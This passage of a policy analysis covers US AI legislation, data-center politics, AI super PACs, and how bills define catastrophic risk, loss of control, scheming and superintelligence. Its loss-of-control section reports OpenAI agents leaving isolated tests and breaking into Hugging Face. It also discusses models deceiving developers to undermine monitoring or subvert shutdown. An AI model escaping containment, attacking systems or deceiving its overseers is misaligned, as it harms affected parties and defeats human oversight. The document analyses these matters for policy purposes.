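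The margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws. After the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little reason to keep fighting, and even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it. Opponents of the moratorium also had reasons other than concern for children and creators. Many Republican governors, for example, objected to Washington overriding the states.

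Blackburn's argument was about children and country music, but it also helped protect state laws on other subjects. Only weeks before the vote, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. California passed its own law on frontier models, SB 53, that September. The moratorium would probably have blocked the main requirements of both.

Her compromise with Cruz shows that this protection was fragile. The compromise would have exempted laws like SB 243, at least in part, but not the RAISE Act. Anyone who wants to override state rules on frontier models can therefore weaken the opposition by leaving child-safety laws alone. President Trump took this approach in his executive order of December 2025. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not state protections for children. Preemption has also returned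 in Congress, where a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Federal proposals on jobs

Legislators who talk about AI and jobs agree much less about what to do. In November 2025, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. A month later, four senators introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which aims to improve forecasts of AI's effects on work and make training programs more effective, according to *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI’s Impact* (2025), from John Hickenlooper's office. Each bill has sponsors from both parties.

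In October 2025, Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate labor committee published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation's work machines could do, so it is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast. The report called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on automation, and shares and board seats for workers. It has no legal force, and Congress has not adopted its proposals.

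| Proposal | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hawley's bill | Nobody knows how many jobs AI replaces | Employers adopt AI | Large employers and federal agencies | Public reports on layoffs |
| PREPARE Act | Workers and schools cannot plan | AI changes the skills employers need | Mainly the government | Better forecasts and training |
| Sanders's report | Workers lose jobs and income | Owners automate to raise profits | Large companies and their owners | Shorter week, automation tax, shared ownership |

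All three proposals accept that AI may soon do a great deal of human work. That is close to the researchers' premise about how capable AI could become, which Sanders accepts in a strong form. The proposals don't address whether people can control AI, and a perfectly obedient system could replace an accountant at least as well as a dangerous one.

The layoff reports would resemble those proposed by Chan and colleagues, who want companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Both would create public data where little exists. But layoffs would be a poor measure of recursive self-improvement, since a company could automate most of its research while still hiring.

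According to Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley said when he announced the reporting bill that AI was "already replacing American workers" and that experts thought it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Amodei, the head of an AI company, had given the same range in an interview that May, so the warning was already in terms of jobs when Hawley repeated it.

The effects measured so far are smaller. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. By mid-2026, AI had become the reason American companies most often gave for cutting jobs, although some may cite it to avoid admitting that sales are weak. National unemployment has stayed far below 10%. But Hawley's five years run until 2030, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

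### A frontier testing bill as a defense of jobs

For AI safety researchers, Hawley's most important bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to a testing program at the Department of Energy before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would gather evidence on "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. It would also assess whether systems could reach superintelligence and recommend ways to manage or prevent it, possibly including nationalization.

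On X, Hawley presented this as a bill about jobs. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes him as writing that "Congress can't allow American jobs…to take a back seat to AI". The quotation omits something after "jobs", so his post may have given other reasons too. His official announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), listed national security and civil liberties ahead of "labor protections". Neither his statement nor Blumenthal's mentioned loss of control or superintelligence.

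An advocacy group described the same bill differently. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, said it would require tests for "weaponization and loss-of-control risks" and gather evidence for possible rules on superintelligence. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bill's list of adverse incidents also includes "a significant erosion" of healthy labor markets. Hawley chose to emphasize this part of the list, which voters would recognize.

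| Element | Researchers' case for the bill | Hawley's case on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People could lose control of AI | Americans could lose their jobs |
| Cause | Companies deploy systems that nobody fully understands | Companies put AI ahead of workers |
| Responsible party | Developers of the most advanced systems | Big technology companies |
| Remedy | Federal testing before deployment | The same |

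Other jobs proposals are based on the researchers' expectations about AI capability but offer a different remedy. Hawley gave a new reason for the remedy the researchers already supported. This is attractive to a safety researcher because the law would apply to the same systems regardless of what Hawley said on X.

The reason for passing a bill still matters when officials have to run the program it creates. A laboratory can test whether a model helps to design a weapon or tries to avoid being shut down. It is much harder to define a test result that would count as a threat to employment, and the models that are best at useful work would probably look the most threatening. If Congress passed the bill to save jobs, officials could face pressure to focus on economic forecasts. If unemployment then stayed low, opponents could say the program had no purpose.

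Advocates encourage legislators to present AI in similar ways. The *AI Legislative Guide*, written for legislative offices by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology, recommends five issues in this order: the public's say over AI, jobs, company liability, children, and safeguards. The guide refers to "catastrophic scenarios" only under safeguards, where it also recommends mandatory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The other four issues leave out most of what the researchers are asking for.

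Hawley's description of the bill did not affect which committee received it. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and not to the committee that handles labor. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since that referral. But the sponsors' argument for the bill has changed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they sent congressional leaders a letter in September 2026 asking for a vote. In it, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to computer systems. After the Hugging Face attack, they could argue for the bill by citing one of the dangers it was written to test for.

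## Electricity bills and corporate power as reasons to regulate AI

Many voters in 2026 encountered AI through data centers and higher electricity bills. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who sponsored one of the Senate's jobs bills and one of its chatbot bills, lost his seat that November to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who called him "the face of data centers". Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes data centers as central to Brown's campaign. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that helped them.

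### How a data center can raise household bills

A large AI data center can draw 100 megawatts or more, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. If supply is tight, the extra demand raises the price of power for everyone in the region. The utility may also need new lines and substations. Its rates cover that spending plus a profit that regulators allow, and the regulators decide how much each class of customer pays. If the data center then uses less power than its owner asked for, or never opens, other customers can be left paying for equipment they didn't need.

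The price effect is easiest to see at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to them. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay much of it. Part of the demand was a forecast, so customers could be paying for data centers that didn't exist yet.

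In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a rule to address the cost of lines and substations for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and other parts of the state. The rule requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay each month for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

Suppose AEP Ohio builds equipment for a 100-megawatt data center and has to recover $10 million a year (an invented figure), but the data center uses only 40 megawatts. If the data center paid in proportion to its use, it would pay $4 million and leave $6 million to other customers. Under the 85% rule, it pays $8.5 million and leaves $1.5 million. The rule also discouraged speculative requests for power. AEP Ohio had received requests for more than 30,000 megawatts, and only about 13,000 remained after the rule took effect.

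Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that consumers, not developers, pay for infrastructure improvements. The Ohio rule directly addresses her complaint, but it does not address safety researchers' concerns because it applies in the same way whether a data center runs a harmless model or a dangerous one.

### The case for data centers

Data centers don't always raise rates. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so when the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower rates by spreading that cost over more sales. This is compatible with what happened at PJM, because a new customer raises rates when the grid lacks spare capacity, and the comparison mostly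 covers years before the high auction prices reached customers.

President Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). A data center can pay a great deal of property tax to a small county, but states often give some of the money back. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. That figure overstates the loss if some of the data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. A county can also gain revenue even when the state loses it.

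### Local opposition

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter. The $130 billion includes both blocked projects and projects that may only open late, and outsiders can't easily check the total because Data Center Watch sells the project-level data.

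Polls show broad opposition to AI data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found less opposition, but it rose quickly, from 49% in a survey ending in March to 61% in one that ran from mid-June to mid-July.

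Electricity bills matter less in these polls than in campaign speeches. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, half mentioned the resources the centers consume, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned economic costs, a category that includes utility bills, the cost of living and taxpayer funding. Worrying about the environment made people 26 points more likely to oppose a data center, compared with only 8 points for worrying about the cost and supply of energy. This fits the British trial in which environmental harms scored highest. Most of the remaining opponents had concerns about AI itself.

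The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share was already high, so it had less room to grow, but anger at data centers apparently didn't turn into new support for regulating AI.

### From town bans to a national moratorium

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, Data Center Watch reports. Maine came within one House vote of passing one. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, through an order by Governor Kathy Hochul. The order blocks large new data centers for up to a year to protect the environment and the energy grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's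 first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures and voted for restrictions in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell lists four Ohio towns that banned data centers above 25 megawatts, the same threshold as the AEP rule, and five that banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The overall result is remarkable, even though some of the Illinois measures were only advisory and the places that vote on data centers are likely to be places where somebody wants to build one. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns.

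In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, saying it would give democracy time to catch up with the technology. In a *Guardian* article that month, he had combined nearly the whole range of worries about AI in one argument. He wrote about the billionaires investing in AI, lost jobs, communities fighting data centers over water and soaring electricity bills, and the fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in control of the planet. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passes national safeguards on matters including safety, jobs and electricity prices. Congress has not passed the bill.

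The New York order's moratorium ends after a year at most, whatever has happened in AI research. The federal bill's moratorium would end on different terms, which would give companies that wanted to build again a reason to accept safety rules. This cleverly connects a remedy voters already want with one that researchers want. The bill would do less to slow AI directly, because companies could build abroad or make better use of the computers they have.

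The link between electricity bills and AI regulation is also easy to break. At the White House in March 2026, several of the largest AI and cloud companies pledged to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge is voluntary, but if the companies keep it, Sanders will lose a popular part of his argument.

### A few companies deciding for everyone

The core of the argument from corporate power is that a handful of companies decide how fast to develop AI, what to release and how much risk to accept, and nobody outside them has voted on any of it. The argument applies even if AI never escapes human control, because an obedient AI could still give its owners enormous influence over wages, news and elections. If the companies are also risking everyone's lives, their power to decide alone is even harder to justify.

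Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has called for "AI populists". Populists set ordinary people against an elite, and AI companies are an easy elite to name. Casar and Sanders also sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. Complaints about AI combine easily. In one sentence to Sledge (2026) for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained about data centers, AI systems that nobody asked for, and companies that say their products will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

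Republicans also object to AI companies' power and to their effect on electricity bills. At a conservative conference in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley described AI as the project of a wealthy technological elite that had little use for the working man. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed barring utilities from charging residents more to serve the largest data centers. The left and the right name the same companies, but the left tends to blame concentrated wealth, while the right tends to blame an elite that despises ordinary people's way of life.

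In June 2026, Sanders and Trump each proposed that the American public should own stakes in AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to Washington to discuss the idea with them. Public ownership would spread the profits, but whether it would also spread the power depends on whether the shares carry votes and who casts them. It could even undermine safety, because a government that earned money from AI companies would lose revenue whenever it slowed them down.

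Competition creates a similar conflict. People who fear concentrated power usually want more companies developing frontier AI. Many safety researchers fear a race in which companies cut corners to keep up with each other, and inspectors can watch three laboratories more easily than thirty. Rules that bind every developer would satisfy both groups, but breaking up the leading company might satisfy only those who fear concentrated power.

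### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives gave critics fresh evidence of their power by trying to influence the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

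The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind that network.

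Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. But Public First Action gave about $24 million to three super PACs. Either that money came from other donors or the condition did not cover everything Anthropic gave. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because this kind of nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

Both networks ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans and tailored their ads to each party. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs ran similar ads for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. None of these four ads mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often left it out. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already reported this omission in the Texas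 primaries, where groups with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC supported at least seven candidates.

One exception was an ad promoting AI that a third group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought in Kansas. The ad warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). None of the ads these reporters describe made the case for AI safety to voters, though others may have.

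Running ads on issues other than AI makes sense if the main audience is politicians. A member of Congress knows who paid for an ad even if the voters don't, and will remember whether the money helped or hurt, so the best ad is about whatever wins votes in the district. Leading the Future's ads against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on catastrophic risks, attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Legislators elsewhere could still see the spending as a warning against writing such laws.

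| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
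| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won the general election |

The figures for New York and South Carolina come from Stan and the others from White, who gives nearly $4.1 million for South Carolina.

Micah Lasher, who defeated Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a rejection of it. The result also did not show that industry money wins elections, since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents. The race consumed a large part of the two networks' budgets. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this one (a slightly lower total than Stan's), and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

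In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but that reads too much into them. Republicans lost in many places that year, including most of those whom either network supported.

By White's count, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was the cryptocurrency industry's spending against Brown in Ohio. The midterms showed that AI money could not guarantee victory and that data centers had become a useful line of attack, but they did not really test a safety message. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

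### Whether safety language serves the companies

Anthropic sells AI and pays for a campaign to regulate it, which invites suspicion about its motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. A large firm could welcome rules that look like a burden because it can easily afford a license or an audit that may ruin a small competitor.

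Critics on the left make a different charge, that safety language shifts blame from companies to machines. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, answered an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. They wrote that harms follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from those people and corporations. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that warnings of doom and promises of paradise both advertise the product, because both imply that it is almost unimaginably powerful.

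Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if governments allow only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI, they create the concentration of power that many people fear. They say this also makes society more fragile, because everyone depends on the same few systems.

The safety side has good answers to some of these objections. The president of OpenAI and one of the industry's biggest investors have spent heavily against safety rules, which would be odd if the rules mainly benefited large AI companies. Drafters can also exempt small firms, as California did when it reserved the heaviest duties in its frontier law for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence in their experiments that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms.

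The answers are weaker where a company supports rules that would barely change what it does. When Anthropic endorsed that California law in 2025, it said the law would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Making a practice compulsory still has value, since a company can no longer drop it when a competitor gets ahead. But such an endorsement is little evidence of whether the company would accept a rule that stopped it from training its next model, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedies that suit it.

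The critics and the researchers agree more on remedies than on language. Gebru and her co-authors asked for transparency and for companies to be accountable for what they build. Independently audited reports on how far a company has automated its research would provide some of both. The two groups would disagree about a law against superintelligence, because the critics regard superintelligence as a fantasy that helps to sell chatbots.

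## How bills define catastrophe, loss of control and superintelligence

Candidates can campaign against superintelligence without defining it, and politicians use the word to mean very different things. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The article is about a bill that would make building superintelligence a crime. No court could apply that bill using Trump's meaning, which would cover even ordinary chatbots.

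### Why a statute needs thresholds

People have to be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them. In the United States, a court can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to follow. A prosecutor also has to prove that somebody broke the law, which is easier when the law specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money than when it uses a phrase like "grave danger". And a small agency needs an easy way to decide which of thousands of AI developers to watch.

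California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

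These criteria help to explain why legislators like to measure computing power. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers can estimate the number in advance with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the limit. California also counts later rounds of training, so a developer can exceed the limit after finishing the original model.

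The testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses the same limit of 10²⁶. The superintelligence bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would temporarily pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That pause would cover both models in the example.

Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth as many in about 27 months. If AI doubled the speed of this progress, the same drop would take about 13 months. Recursive self-improvement would make a threshold based on computing power go out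 of date sooner.

The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold, because they tend to spend what they save on larger training runs. The models that fell below it would be less advanced, but their abilities would recently have been at the frontier. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, whose opening findings acknowledge that such models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. The federal bill's threshold would be harder to change, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution approving any new definition the energy secretary proposed.

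SB 53 has a different gap, because its duties for large developers apply only above a revenue threshold. A company that raised billions from investors and tried to build superintelligence without selling anything first would be exempt from those duties.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California's legislature first tried to define an AI catastrophe in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill used the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately or recklessly, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill set no number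 for "mass casualties".

Loss of control influenced the bill's requirements for companies, though that list did not name it. Companies would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

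SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, uses "catastrophic risk" instead. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

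- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Compared with SB 1047, this definition replaces "mass casualties" with a number, doubles the dollar threshold and drops the catch-all. It also adds evasion of control as a separate route to catastrophe. The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage, and it excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover a model that the armed forces use lawfully.

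The legal consequences of the definition changed more than the definition itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, summarize their assessments and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, and each carries a penalty of at most $1 million.

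New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies also had to report some warning signs, such as a model acting without a user's request, if these were evidence of a higher risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version closely follows California's definition, including the threshold of more than 50 people, and drops the ban on risky releases. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The amended duties begin on January 1, 2027.

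### Three cases under California's definition

Under SB 53, faster AI research is not in itself a catastrophic risk. If AI agents made a laboratory's research five times faster, the speedup would matter legally only if it created a material risk of a large harm by one of the listed routes, for example because the laboratory would soon have a model it could not control. A large developer that concluded there was such a risk would have to manage it and tell the state about it. A developer that sincerely and reasonably disagreed could comply with the law without telling anyone about the speedup.

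An employee who thought the company was wrong would have limited protection, because SB 53's special whistleblower rules cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who noticed how fast the work was going, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Suppose people lose control gradually. Over a year, one developer's agents exceed their instructions 200 times at different companies, and each incident costs $10 million to fix. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each incident reaches only 1% of it. If nobody is injured, the developer may not have to report any of them. Even one broken arm could make an incident reportable, because developers must report loss of control that causes any bodily injury.

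SB 53 does not define "single incident". A prosecutor could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents attacking the same target together are one incident, but the argument would be much weaker for unconnected failures months apart. A careful developer might treat 200 small failures as evidence that a large one is foreseeable, and the law would then require the developer to address that risk. SB 1047 was more flexible, at least for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, because it let a series of attacks count toward its threshold.

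People could also lose control gradually, without any incident and without an AI evading it. They may hand over one decision after another because AI decides well, then find that they can no longer take those decisions back.

Still, legislators had a good reason for the single-incident rule. Without it, thousands of unrelated thefts could add up to $1 billion, and any widely used model might count as catastrophic. The rule separates disasters from the ordinary harm that comes with a popular product, but it also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents.

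The last case is a single event that kills 51 people, one more than the threshold. Fifty deaths and one serious injury would also exceed it. Whether the event meets the definition also depends on its cause. The deaths would count if a model had given a terrorist expert-level help with a nerve agent. They probably would not count if a hospital's AI system miscalculated a dose while doing the job its operators intended, because the system would not have evaded control and a human who carelessly made the same mistake would not usually be guilty of murder or assault.

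SB 53 puts human extinction in the same category as those 51 deaths, with no higher tier. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people and leave no survivors to recover, which is how Bostrom distinguishes existential disasters from endurable ones. Companies may set several tiers in their own plans, but the law doesn't require them to.

This could matter a great deal for prevention, partly because SB 53 does not define "material". A 1% chance of 51 deaths amounts to about half a death on average, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000. A company lawyer who took "material" to mean "reasonably likely" would include the smaller danger and leave out the larger one, while a lawyer who also weighed severity would include both.

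### Loss of control and scheming

SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" but does not define it. Whether developers have to report a loss of control depends mostly on whether somebody gets hurt. When OpenAI's agents left their isolated tests and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there were no known injuries, so this part of the law does not seem to cover the attack.

Another part might cover what OpenAI's agents did. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. But the deception has to materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, not of whether they would deceive OpenAI. Lawyers could argue about each of these conditions.

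The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has the opposite problem. It lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", any one of which is enough to meet the definition. Some are close to what researchers mean, such as an AI that subverts a shutdown mechanism or changes its safety constraints without permission. Others are very broad, such as behaving contrary to an instruction. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English.

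A court might read the list more narrowly. The final item, about unpredictable behavior that harms humanity, begins with "otherwise", which could imply that the earlier items must be harmful too. The wording on jobs, which Hawley emphasized on X, is also loose. The bill counts an erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident, so on a literal reading all three would have to be eroded.

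Such a broad definition does little harm in this bill because it mainly serves as a guide for government testers, who want to find small failures before they become large ones. The bill fines companies daily for refusing to take part in the testing or for releasing a model without taking part, not for having a model that behaves badly in a test. The same wording would cause serious problems in a law that punished every loss of control.

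Neither text requires that people be unable to regain control, although the stricter research definitions do. The omission is sensible because a statute that required proof of permanence would apply too late, but it means that a ten-minute escape and a permanent one can meet the same definition.

Scheming keeps more of its technical meaning when it is written into law. Researchers use the word for an AI that hides its real aims from its developers while it pursues them. The Senate bill defines it as deceiving designers or operators, including by concealing true capabilities and objectives or by trying, even unsuccessfully, to subvert oversight or shutdown. Scheming is hard to prove because a tester has to tell deception from an honest mistake, and there is no fully reliable way to discover a model's true objectives.

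Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, describes loss of control differently. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office's summary of his bill, warns that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives and treats self-awareness as part of the danger. The focus on objectives fits the research, but a system could resist correction without being aware, and neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill requires awareness. Sherman's version is easier to picture, though it may reassure people who are confident that machines can never be conscious.

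### Superintelligence as a legal category

The definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable a system has to be and whether it also has to be dangerous.

| Text | Ability required | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | None, as it is a petition |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed humans in most domains or tasks | And can work alone for long periods, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape control | Government studies it and plans for it |
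| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or could disempower humanity | Ban, with prison terms |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 23 | Exceed humans in most domains or tasks | Or could destroy or disempower humanity | Ban, with prison terms |

Most of these thresholds are well below what researchers usually call superintelligence. A system that matches people in most tasks is closer to AGI. The bills also don't specify which humans a system is compared with. A model might outperform an average adult at law, chemistry and chess but do worse than the best specialist in each. There is no agreed list of tasks either, so a prosecutor and a defendant could each choose tasks that favored their side.

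The Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires all of its conditions to be met, so an AI that could outthink everybody alive would not qualify if it had no potential to modify itself. The definition combines superintelligence, self-improvement and loss of control into one concept. The bill also mentions "existential threats to humanity" among the things the testing program should help Congress assess, but it does not define them.

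Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system can count as superintelligence through either exceptional ability or extreme danger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included systems that only match human performance. In the bill as introduced, the ability test seems to require systems to exceed human performance. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Stan both describe the later version that way, and both mention the destruction of humanity, which the earlier summary did not.

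The words "destruction or disempowerment" come closer to describing existential risk than anything in SB 53. They cover an outcome in which people survive but lose all control over their future. But the earlier summary gave overthrowing or "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, which is a much smaller event. A skilled propaganda machine might undermine a government while leaving humanity able to run its own affairs.

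Proving the danger would be harder still. Unless an AI had tried to take over, a prosecutor would have to show what it could do, probably through experts who disagreed. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech in favor of Britain's proposed ban that described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The description is vivid but gives a company little help in deciding whether the model it is training would break the law.

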